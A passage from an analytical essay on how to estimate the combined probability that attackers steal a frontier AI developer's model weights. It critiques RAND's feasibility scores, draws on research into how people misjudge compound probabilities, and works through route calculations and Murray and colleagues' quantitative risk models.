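But criminal groups can recruit insiders. RAND gives OC3 a score of 4 for bribery too. If the group has a 70% chance of bribing an employee, the employee has a 70% chance of planting the device, and the other step also has a 70% chance, the route succeeds about 34% of the time (0.7³). The imaginary attacker in the last row is therefore close to a real one. The problem also shrinks in the higher classes. An OC4 operation has 100 people from several professions, so one team may well be good at both steps.

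### A softer target than a leading developer

RAND's scores are for a company with SL1 protections, which RAND considers unreliable against "all but the most trivial attackers". Better defences lower an attacker's chances at each step, and the reductions multiply. If they cut the chance at each step of a four-step route from 80% to 40%, the chance of completing the route falls from 41% to 2.6%. For the better-defended company, the SL1 figures are therefore twice too high for a single step but 16 times too high for the route. This is probably the best argument that the ratings overstate combined risk, and it is strongest for long routes, where multiplying the ratings might seem most likely to understate the risk.

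The argument assumes that the new defences hold or fail independently. If one shared weakness lets the attacker bypass them at two of the four steps, the chance of completing the route rises from 2.6% to about 10%. A route can also start at a supplier with ordinary protections, as the Cursor intrusion did. This is a good reason for RAND's SL3 benchmark to require supply chain security in line with the developer's own.

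Organisations that spend heavily on security can still suffer severe breaches. RAND lists US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among the victims, though such organisations attract more attacks than most and their breaches get more news coverage.

The scores are also from 2024, and RAND warned that feasibility could change substantially. It marked seven vectors, including social engineering, as liable to change very rapidly. It did not mark finding zero-days, but GPT-6 Astra has since succeeded at all of Irregular's single tasks on finding and exploiting flaws, so an amateur's score of 1 for zero-days may now be too low.

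### Expert judgement in the benchmarks

Even if the scores ignore combinations, RAND's security levels don't. RAND adjusted them through repeated consultation with experts, and many of the resulting measures obstruct several routes at once:

- SL2 concentrates copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems.
- SL3 lets authorised users work with the weights only through software that makes copying harder.
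- SL4 adds a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the weight store, which slows any theft over the network, however the attacker got in.

RAND also advises developers at SL3 to assume that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities, which is close to assuming they already have a foothold. A developer that meets the full benchmark may therefore be well protected against combinations that the scores don't reflect.

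This is a good defence of the benchmarks, but it doesn't help anyone who reuses the scores to estimate risk, because RAND's adjustments changed the lists of measures and not the scores. The defence also relies on experts being able to judge how likely a combined attack is to succeed, and decades of psychological research have found that people are not very good at this kind of judgement.

### How people judge combined events

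Bar-Hillel tested such judgements in *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973) by asking people to choose between bets. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe three types of bet, which involved drawing marbles from a bag and returning each marble before the next draw:

| Bet | True chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw one red marble from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
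| Draw seven reds in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| Draw at least one red in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one red in seven. Both times they chose the less likely event. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to anchoring, which means starting from an available number and adjusting it too little. People started from the chance of red on each draw, 90% or 10%, and therefore overestimated the chance that every event happens and underestimated the chance that at least one does.

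The true chances differ by only two percentage points, so the choices show the direction of the error but not its size. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) measured the size in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*. Students learned the contents of several boxes of marbles, then estimated the chance of drawing particular marbles from two of them. Students working from memory overestimated this chance by 20 percentage points on average. Those who could see their own estimates for the separate boxes overestimated it by 8 points. In another experiment, more practice with the boxes did not change the overestimate.

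Most of the students working from memory seemed to average the two chances, giving more weight to the smaller. For chances of 50% and 80%, putting 80% of the weight on the smaller gives 56%. The true chance of both is 40%, and even if the events were dependent, it could be no higher than 50%, the Fréchet upper bound.

*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) attributes such errors instead to random noise in what people recall. But Nilsson and colleagues found that students who gave less consistent estimates were no more likely to rate a combination above one of its parts, which counts against that explanation.

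A plausible story can cause the same error. Tversky and Kahneman point out in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) that a combination of events can seem more typical than one of the events alone. "An attacker tricks an engineer and steals the backup keys" may sound more likely than "an attacker steals the backup keys", even though the second includes every case of the first.

People's estimates also tend towards the middle of the scale. In *Subjective probability is modulated by emotions* (Abel, Schulz and Nelson, 2025), 162 people estimated the chances of drawing different sequences from a jar of 90 blue and 10 yellow balls. The chance is 73% for three blues in a row and 8% for two blues followed by a yellow, but the average estimates were only about 15 percentage points apart. Some people may have thought the yellow ball could come at any point in the sequence, but that would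 raise the 8% only to 24%.

The evidence on how people judge the chance of "at least one" event is more mixed, because some people calculate instead of guessing. *Understanding Cumulative Risk* (McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird, 2008) reviews experiments by Doyle in which participants most often multiplied the yearly risk by the number of years. For a 5% yearly risk over ten years, this gives 50%, when the true figure is 40%. But 16% to 28% of participants, depending on the topic, didn't recognise that the cumulative risk grows with time.

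A list of small risks can also make the total seem smaller. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, told some people that they had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. A second group saw the same figure and its breakdown by seven kinds of flea, each with a chance of around 8%. The second group judged infection less likely on average. Most still answered close to 58%, but a minority gave much lower answers, and some of them had averaged the seven figures instead of adding them. A reader of RAND's table could make a similar mistake with a column of low scores.

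### The multiple-stage fallacy

People who multiply probabilities can make the opposite error. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky warns against dividing an outcome into many stages, giving each a cautious probability, and multiplying them. His example is statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump about a 50% chance of passing each. After Trump had passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but the prediction-market estimate was 74%.

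Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes behind such forecasts:

- People multiply the chances they would give each stage today, instead of asking how likely it would be if every earlier stage had already succeeded.
- They overlook other ways to reach the outcome, so some of the stages may be unnecessary.
- They avoid very high probabilities, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

The same thing can happen with an intrusion when attackers differ in skill. Suppose half of them have a 90% chance of completing each of six steps and the other half have a 10% chance. Multiplying the average chance of 50% across the six steps gives 1.6%, but the actual chance that a randomly chosen attacker completes all six is about 27%. An intruder who has already completed four steps is almost certainly from the more skilled half, with an 81% chance of completing the last two.

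Some readers of Yudkowsky's post objected to calling this a fallacy. One saw little evidence that it happens often, and another recalled that the best forecasters in a large forecasting project routinely broke questions into stages. Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one takes the earlier successes into account. One failed forecast, chosen after the event, is also weak evidence of how common the mistake is. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki version of the argument, acknowledges that a low estimate of Trump's chances may have been reasonable in 2015. The clearer mistake was to imply that he would still have only a 50% chance at each remaining stage after passing four.

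### How the two errors fit together

In the experiments, people who judge a whole chain intuitively tend to stay too close to the chances of its parts, so their answer is too high. Yudkowsky's warning is about estimating the parts and multiplying them, which can give too low an answer because multiplication compounds any excess caution in the estimates.

Caution doesn't always lower the product, though. Suppose someone's estimates are always halfway between the true chance and 50%, and a route has four independent steps:

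| True chance at each step | Estimate for each step | True chance for the route | Product of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 66% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 6% |
| 10% | 30% | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Reluctance to give extreme probabilities, the third mistake Yudkowsky describes, makes the product of the step probabilities too low when the steps are easy and too high when they are hard. It therefore understates the risk from strong attackers and overstates the risk from weak ones. The first mistake he describes, ignoring what earlier successes imply, lowers the estimate for both kinds of attacker if success at one step makes the next more likely.

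RAND's experts don't seem to have avoided the ends of the scale, since they used them for most of the OC1 and OC5 scores. But the bands at each end are wide, and a reader who replaces each score with the middle of its band pulls the estimates away from 0% and 100%, just as avoiding the ends would. Five steps with a score of 5 have a 59% chance of all succeeding if each has a 90% chance, and a 95% chance if each has a 99% chance. For three steps with a score of 1, the chance is one in 1,000 at 10% each and one in a million at 1% each.

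The experiments suggest that the scores themselves could also be too high for vectors with demanding prerequisites, because experts may average probabilities that they should multiply. Each score combines the chances that the weakness exists, that the attacker can exploit it and that the attacker is willing to try. If each of the three has an independent 70% chance, the combined chance is 34%, a score of 2, but an expert who averaged them would answer 70%, a score of 4.

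Ratings of broad vectors can instead be too low, because an attacker needs only one of many attempts to work. If a company has 100 employees and a deceptive email has an independent 2% chance of fooling each one, the chance of fooling at least one is 87%. An expert who started from 2% and adjusted too little would rate social engineering too low. RAND's experts evidently avoided this mistake, since they gave social engineering a 5 for OC3, but they may have had more trouble with less familiar vectors.

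Anchoring may also have affected the ratings, because RAND showed its experts tentative scores before asking for corrections. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Following a tentative score from other experts is much more reasonable than following a wheel, because the score contains real information, but one that was too high or too low might still have gone uncorrected.

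All these experiments tested students or members of the public, often on draws of marbles or balls with fixed odds. Security specialists may do better in their own field. An intuitive estimate higher than the product of the steps' probabilities could also be right for an intrusion, because one step often makes the next easier.

### Which way the ratings mislead

The direction of the error depends on what a reader does with the ratings:

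| Use of the ratings | Likely error | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Taking one high score as the chance of theft | Too high | The score counts partial progress against an average company |
| Multiplying OC3 scores when no single attacker has all the skills | Too high | Insiders and criminal groups have different strengths |
| Treating successive steps as alternatives | Too high | The later scores already include the earlier steps |
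| Treating every score of 1 as zero | Too low | Several small chances can add up to a large one |
| Multiplying scores along a route through an average company | Usually too low | The calculation counts prerequisites twice and ignores what each success reveals or makes easier |
| Multiplying the same scores for a well-defended developer | Either | The scores are too high for the target, but the multiplication ignores footholds |

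The last case matters most for model weights. Suppose a route has three steps, each rated at 50%, so multiplying the ratings gives 12.5%. The developer has strengthened its outer defences, so the true chance of getting in is 20%. If an intruder who gets in has an 80% chance at each of the other two steps, the true chance for the route is 12.8%, and the errors almost cancel. If the developer has also strengthened its internal defences, so that each later step has a 60% chance, the route's chance falls to 7.2% and the ratings overstate the risk. If an intruder can move freely once inside, with a 95% chance at each later step, the route's chance is 18% and the ratings understate the risk.

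## How can a developer estimate the likelihood of a combined intrusion?

RAND's ratings can err in either direction, so a developer that wants to know its own risk has to estimate the composite likelihood for itself. It could do so in seven steps:

1. Fix the attacker, the target and the period.
2. Draw the routes from outside the company to the stolen weights.
3. Ask experts how likely each step is to succeed in the state the attacker would be in on reaching it.
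4. Add common causes, such as the attacker's skill.
5. Calculate the chance that at least one route succeeds.
6. Report a range, and say which estimates it depends on most.
7. Revise the estimates after red-team exercises, in which specialists attack the company with its permission.

### Fixing the question and drawing the routes

Suppose a developer wants to estimate the chance that one operation by a criminal group with RAND's OC3 budget of $1 million steals the weights of the developer's best model within a year. The estimate applies to the developer's system as it stands today. Insider attacks need a separate estimate because an insider starts from a different position.

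The security team finds two ways in, two ways to reach the weights from there, and one way to get them out:

| Step | Chance of success once the attacker can try it |
|---|---|
| Enter with stolen credentials | 30% |
| Enter through a compromised dependency (outside code that the company's software uses) | 20% |
| Reach the weights by privilege escalation (turning a limited account into a powerful one) | 40% |
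| Reach a less secure copy of the weights | 30% |
| Exfiltrate the weights (send them out of the company) | 50% |

These are conditional probabilities, so the expert needs to know what the attacker already has. A developer could ask, "If an intruder is logged in as an ordinary engineer and nobody has noticed, how likely are they to gain control of an account that can read the weights?" This is better than asking "How feasible is privilege escalation?", which leaves the expert to guess the attacker's starting point.

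The team should also ask separately about each way in. A stolen password might put the intruder on an engineer's laptop, while a compromised dependency might put them on a server that builds software, where escalation could be easier. In this example, the experts give the same answers for both.

### Calculating the result

The attacker gets in if either entry works, reaches the weights if either onward step works, and then has to exfiltrate them:

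- Getting in: 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%
- Reaching the weights, once in: 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 58%
- Theft: 0.44 × 0.58 × 0.5 = 12.8%

Real networks rarely divide into stages this neatly, and they need the attack graph methods described earlier.

Two shortcuts give wrong estimates. Considering only the best route, stolen credentials followed by privilege escalation, gives 6% (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5), less than half the correct figure. Treating all four routes as independent, with chances of 6%, 4.5%, 4% and 3%, gives 16.4%. This is too high because it allows the attacker four separate attempts at exfiltration, when all four routes depend on the same one.

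The 12.8% estimate applies if the group tries every option open to it and a failed attempt doesn't alert anyone. If the group had the resources to try only one way in and one way onward, 6% would be correct.

### Adding the attacker's skill

So far every attacker has the same chances. Now suppose that half of the groups that might attack are skilled and half are unskilled:

| Step | Average | Skilled | Unskilled |
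|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Compromised dependency | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Privilege escalation | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Less secure copy | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Exfiltration | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Theft, calculated from the column | 12.8% | 30.9% | 3.0% |

The chance of theft is now 16.9%, the average of 30.9% and 3.0%, even though none of the step averages has changed. Skilled groups would carry out 91% of the successful thefts.

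The result is close to the 16.4% from assuming the routes are independent, but this is a coincidence. With the mixed attackers, the same assumption would give 24%.

It is easier to ask experts about skilled and unskilled attackers separately, with a column for each, and calculate the combined likelihood than to ask for a single estimate that accounts for skill. Most intruders who reach the weights are skilled, so their average chance of exfiltrating the weights is 63%, not 50%. An expert who fully imagined the state of the attack at that point would answer 63%, but this is hard to do intuitively.

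A developer can include a shared flaw in the calculation in the same way. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company's login system has a serious flaw, which would raise the chances for both stolen credentials and privilege escalation to 90%. The chances without the flaw must then be 23% and 34% to keep the averages at 30% and 40%. For the attacker of average skill, the chance of theft rises from 12.8% to 13.7%. The effect is smaller than that of skill because the flaw affects only two of the five steps and is unlikely to exist.

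### Which estimate matters most?

Of the five steps, exfiltration matters most because every route needs it. Raising its chance of success by ten percentage points adds 2.6 points to the overall likelihood of 12.8%, compared with 2.3 for stolen credentials and 1.5 for privilege escalation.

How much an estimate could change the answer also depends on how uncertain it is. Suppose the experts give these ranges:

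| Estimate | Range | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | 20–40% | 10.4–15.1% |
| Compromised dependency | 5–35% | 9.7–15.8% |
| Privilege escalation | 20–60% | 9.7–15.8% |
| Less secure copy | 10–50% | 10.1–15.4% |
| Exfiltration | 30–70% | 7.7–17.9% |
| Share of attackers who are skilled | 20–80% | 8.6–25.3% |

The first five rows start from the single average attacker, and the last row uses the mixed attackers. The share of skilled attackers affects the result more than any of the steps, but a calculation with one average attacker omits it.

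The average attacker's chance of theft is 2% if all five steps are at the bottom of their ranges and 34% if all are at the top. These extremes are unlikely if the experts' errors are independent. In a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each chance at random from its range thousands of times, about 90% of the results would fall between 6% and 21%. But an expert who is too optimistic about one defence is probably too optimistic about others, so the realistic range is wider.

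For the mixed attackers, varying the skilled share across its range and the chance of exfiltration by 40% of its value in either direction gives estimates from 5% to 35%. The developer might therefore report a chance of about one in six, plausibly between 5% and 35%, and say that it depends most on who attacks and whether they could get the weights out. This is much less precise than 16.9%, but the security team can use it to decide where to look.

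### Revising the estimate

A few trials shouldn't change an estimate much. Suppose the developer gives its original 50% estimate for exfiltration the same weight as 16 trials with eight successes. If a red team then succeeds in one of four attempts, the new estimate is 9 out of 20, or 45%. The average attacker's chance of theft falls from 12.8% to 11.5%.

Finding a new route can change the result more than revising an existing estimate. If the red team discovers that a contractor's account gives direct access to the weights, and an attacker has a 10% chance of taking over that account, the chance of theft rises from 12.8% to 16.5%. Changing any existing estimate by ten points would have had a smaller effect.

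The developer also has to decide which attackers the exercise represents. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for an elite external team with access to the system's design and code. Such a team's results belong in the column for skilled attackers, and applying them to all attackers would make the estimate too high. The developer learns little more from ten successes through the same flaw than from one, since a single repair would stop them all.

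### The fullest published attempt

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) carried out much of this procedure for cyber attacks in which the attacker uses AI, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the full method.

The study has nine risk models, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by top-priority state operations. None covers the theft of model weights. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage in dollars if it does. A developer could reuse the first three factors to turn the chance that one operation succeeds into a yearly risk.

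Murray and colleagues estimate an attack's chance of success by dividing it into tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue has 14 tactics, such as getting in, moving between machines and stealing data. The researchers leave out of each model any tactic whose failure wouldn't stop the attack. They first used incident data and case studies to estimate each factor for attackers who get no real benefit from AI, and had a cybersecurity expert review each model.

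They then asked how AI would change the factors. They measured its ability with two benchmarks. Cybench is a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from schemes that pay people to report them. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task and every easier one.

Real models don't solve tasks in such a neat order. The best model on BountyBench at the time solved five tasks, which Murray and colleagues ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. They then counted up from the easiest task for as long as the ranks added up to no more than 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, so they treated the model as able to solve those 14 tasks and no others. This approximation is rough, because the model had solved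 three much harder tasks and missed most of the easy ones.

### Human and simulated experts

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited took part in a Delphi study, in which experts make separate estimates, discuss them, and then revise them. The study covered only one of the nine models, a ransomware attack on a small company by an OC3 group. Each expert still had to make 50 sets of estimates per round, because there were ten factors and five tasks for each benchmark. Each set included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them.

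Murray and colleagues checked whether experts whose estimates were further from the group's average also gave wider ranges, as they probably should if they respect their colleagues' judgement. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it, and another gave the same answer for a factor however difficult the task was.

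For the other eight models, they replaced the human experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different cybersecurity specialists. When they compared the two groups on the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimate of how much AI raises the total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

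This is mildly encouraging for a developer that wants to use simulated experts to estimate each step's chance of success. But agreement with nine people on one model doesn't show that either group was right. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more closely than the humans did, so a narrow range of estimates from the five of them could reflect a single shared opinion.

### How the models treat dependence

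Murray and colleagues do not assume that the tactics are independent. They ask experts for the chance that each tactic succeeds given that the previous one has, and multiply the answers. If sᵢ is success at tactic i and B is the AI's benchmark score, each factor is:

P(sᵢ given sᵢ₋₁ and B)

The benchmark score also accounts for some of the dependence, since an AI that helps with one tactic probably helps with others.

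The full rule for combining probabilities conditions each tactic on all the earlier ones. Murray and colleagues argue that conditioning on only the previous one is equivalent here, because the attack needs every tactic. This is right if each tactic can succeed only after all the earlier ones have, since the latest success then implies the rest. Otherwise, it can miss some of the dependence between tactics. In the earlier example of six steps and two kinds of attacker, the true chance was 27% and multiplying the averages gave 1.6%. If attackers could try every step regardless of the others, conditioning on only the previous step would give 19%.

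The experts' comments suggest that at least some of them considered more than the previous step. For the final technical stage of the ransomware attack, some gave the strongest AI a nearly 100% chance of success, because an attacker who had completed all the earlier tactics would usually know the system's layout.

The models handle some other kinds of dependence less well:

- **Alternative techniques.** When any one of several techniques is enough for a tactic, the calculation treats them as independent. A separate option covers attackers who can try only one.
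- **Repeated tactics.** An attacker may move between machines many times, and the method that worked once will probably work again. The models ask for one probability that covers every use, so the expert has to allow for this in their head.
- **Alternative routes.** The models have a single sequence of tactics. This would give the correct 12.8% for the invented developer, whose options fall into stages, but it has no place for a route that skips a stage, such as the contractor's account.
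- **Skill within a class.** Each model has one type of attacker. In the workshop, experts pointed out that AI might help the weaker OC3 groups much more than the stronger ones, and they had to fold this into a single average.
- **Partial success.** A tactic either succeeds or fails, so a break-in that leaves evidence behind counts the same as a clean one.

Murray and colleagues considered attack trees, which can show several routes, but decided against them. No single network could represent a whole class of targets, there was little data on specific networks, and experts would have had to estimate too many probabilities. These are good reasons for a study of thousands of possible victims, but they hardly apply to a developer studying its own network, which it can inspect and test.

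They combined the estimates with Monte Carlo simulation. Each run draws all its values from a single expert's estimates. This preserves any tendency of that expert to estimate high or low throughout, so the final range doesn't become artificially narrow. Within one expert's estimates, however, the draws for different factors appear to depend on each other only through the benchmark score.

### What the models found

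Murray and colleagues compared the risk without AI, with the best AI of late 2025, and with an AI that can solve every task in the two benchmarks. The best AI of late 2025 raised the expected yearly damage in seven of the nine risk models, most of all for amateur phishing, and the AI that could solve every task raised it further. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the models. AI helped most with the tactics of getting in, running malicious code, and causing the final damage.

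The expected damage fell in the other two models, espionage by top-priority state operations and ransomware against large companies. This was partly because the simulated experts thought that the AI of the time would get in these attackers' way. But they also tended to replace wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities, the simulation uses a distribution whose average is:

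(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If an attacker most likely makes 5 attempts a year, but could make as few as 2 or as many as 38, the average is 10. If the range narrows to between 3 and 7 and the most likely number stays at 5, the average falls to 5. The fall for espionage is therefore weak evidence that AI makes states less dangerous.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, which they describe as illustrations of what such models can provide. The figures for late 2025 are also out of date. Newer AI models did well enough in Irregular's tests that the results for an AI that solves every benchmark task are probably closer to the present.

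### Is this false precision?

A figure such as 12.8% is calculated from five opinions, although it can look like a measurement. Managers may remember it without its range. Small errors in the same direction also build up. If each of the five estimates is a fifth too high, the invented developer's result is 61% too high.

There is also no public record of weight thefts to check the figure against. A developer's own history would be weak evidence, partly because the developer would rarely know how many operations had been attempted. Even if it knew that ten independent operations had all failed, that outcome would be only about twice as likely with a true risk of 6% per operation as with one of 12.8%.

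A threshold on single ratings also has these serious problems. RAND's rule in effect allows any chance up to 20%, a figure with no more evidence behind it than the estimates in the worked example.

RAND's ratings include the earlier steps, so for the invented developer, privilege escalation would have a 17.6% chance (0.44 × 0.4) and the less secure copy a 13.2% chance (0.44 × 0.3). Both would score 1, and the rule would call for no measures against either. Yet an attacker can't reach the weights without one of them, and the chance of theft is 12.8%.

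Explicit estimates, even uncertain ones, make disagreements easier to find. Murray and colleagues give this as a reason to publish their numbers. Two experts who both call a risk "moderate" may have very different probabilities in mind. If they write down their estimates for each step, they may discover that they disagree only about exfiltration, a step they can test.

The composite figure may still be inaccurate, so this reply better supports using it to compare defences than to state that a company's risk is 12.8%. Halving the chance of exfiltration halves the risk of theft whether the true risk is 6% or 30%, as long as the attacker can't find another way to get the weights out.

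### A ceiling on the composite likelihood

RAND defines its security levels in words such as "likely thwart". Suppose SL3 instead required at most a 10% chance that any OC3 attacker steals the weights within a year.

The hypothetical developer, with an estimated likelihood of 16.9%, would fail. Halving the chance of exfiltration for both types of attacker would lower the estimate to 8.5%. Halving the chance of any other single step would leave it at 12.7% or more, but halving the chances of both stolen credentials and privilege escalation would lower it to 9.7%. The developer could choose between reducing exfiltration and reducing those other two steps, whichever cost less. A checklist would require it to adopt every listed measure, including those that made little difference to its own intrusion routes.

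A developer could also lose its level without changing its defences, because a new supplier might open another route or a new AI model might make attackers more capable. If a developer faced five independent operations a year, each could have at most about a 2% chance of success for the total to stay within the yearly 10% limit. The standard would therefore have to specify how many operations to assume, since a developer could otherwise pass by expecting few attacks.

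The rule would also have to specify which part of the range must fall below the ceiling. With exfiltration halved, the developer's best estimate is 8.5%, but the top of its range is still about 18%. A rule based on the best estimate would encourage developers to choose optimistic experts, while one based on the top of the range would encourage them to run more tests but also to overstate their certainty. Either version would need outside auditors who could challenge the routes as well as the numbers.

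Checklists are easier to audit and don't require anyone to estimate what an OC5 operation can do. A sensible compromise might be to keep RAND's lists as a minimum and add a ceiling for OC1 to OC3, where experts agree more and red teams can imitate the attackers reasonably well.

No proposal from 2025 or 2026 seems to define a security level this way. The closest is probably SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored the safety policies of 12 developers. One of its criteria is that developers set a quantitative security threshold that keeps the remaining risk below a stated tolerance. Its example tolerance is a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. This tolerance limits the total risk of harm, of which weight theft is only one source.

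Only two developers scored above zero on that criterion. Google DeepMind scored 50%, partly for referring to RAND's security levels, although those set no limit on the probability of theft. The AI company G42 got the highest score for security goals stated in words. Its policy, which SaferAI helped to write, says that theft by any malicious person or organisation, including a state, should be "highly unlikely" for some of its models. This goal covers every combination of techniques but doesn't include a number. None of the 12 developers published probabilities for its risk models or committed to updating them with red-team findings, which the last step of the procedure would require.

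The newer security standards also describe their goals in words rather than numbers. Thiergart and colleagues define SL5 as protection that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority state operations, and add a list of controls, including a limit like RAND's on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. They also warn that attackers could get data out by combining computing operations that are each authorised, so their draft covers some combinations directly, but it sets no limit on the chance that one succeeds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask what protection for algorithmic insights would "likely be required" against each class of attacker, and they don't give a figure either.

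The research needed to estimate this likelihood may not have been done yet. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a list of project ideas, suggests mapping attackers, their complete sequences of steps, and the likelihood of each sequence at different levels of security and AI capability.
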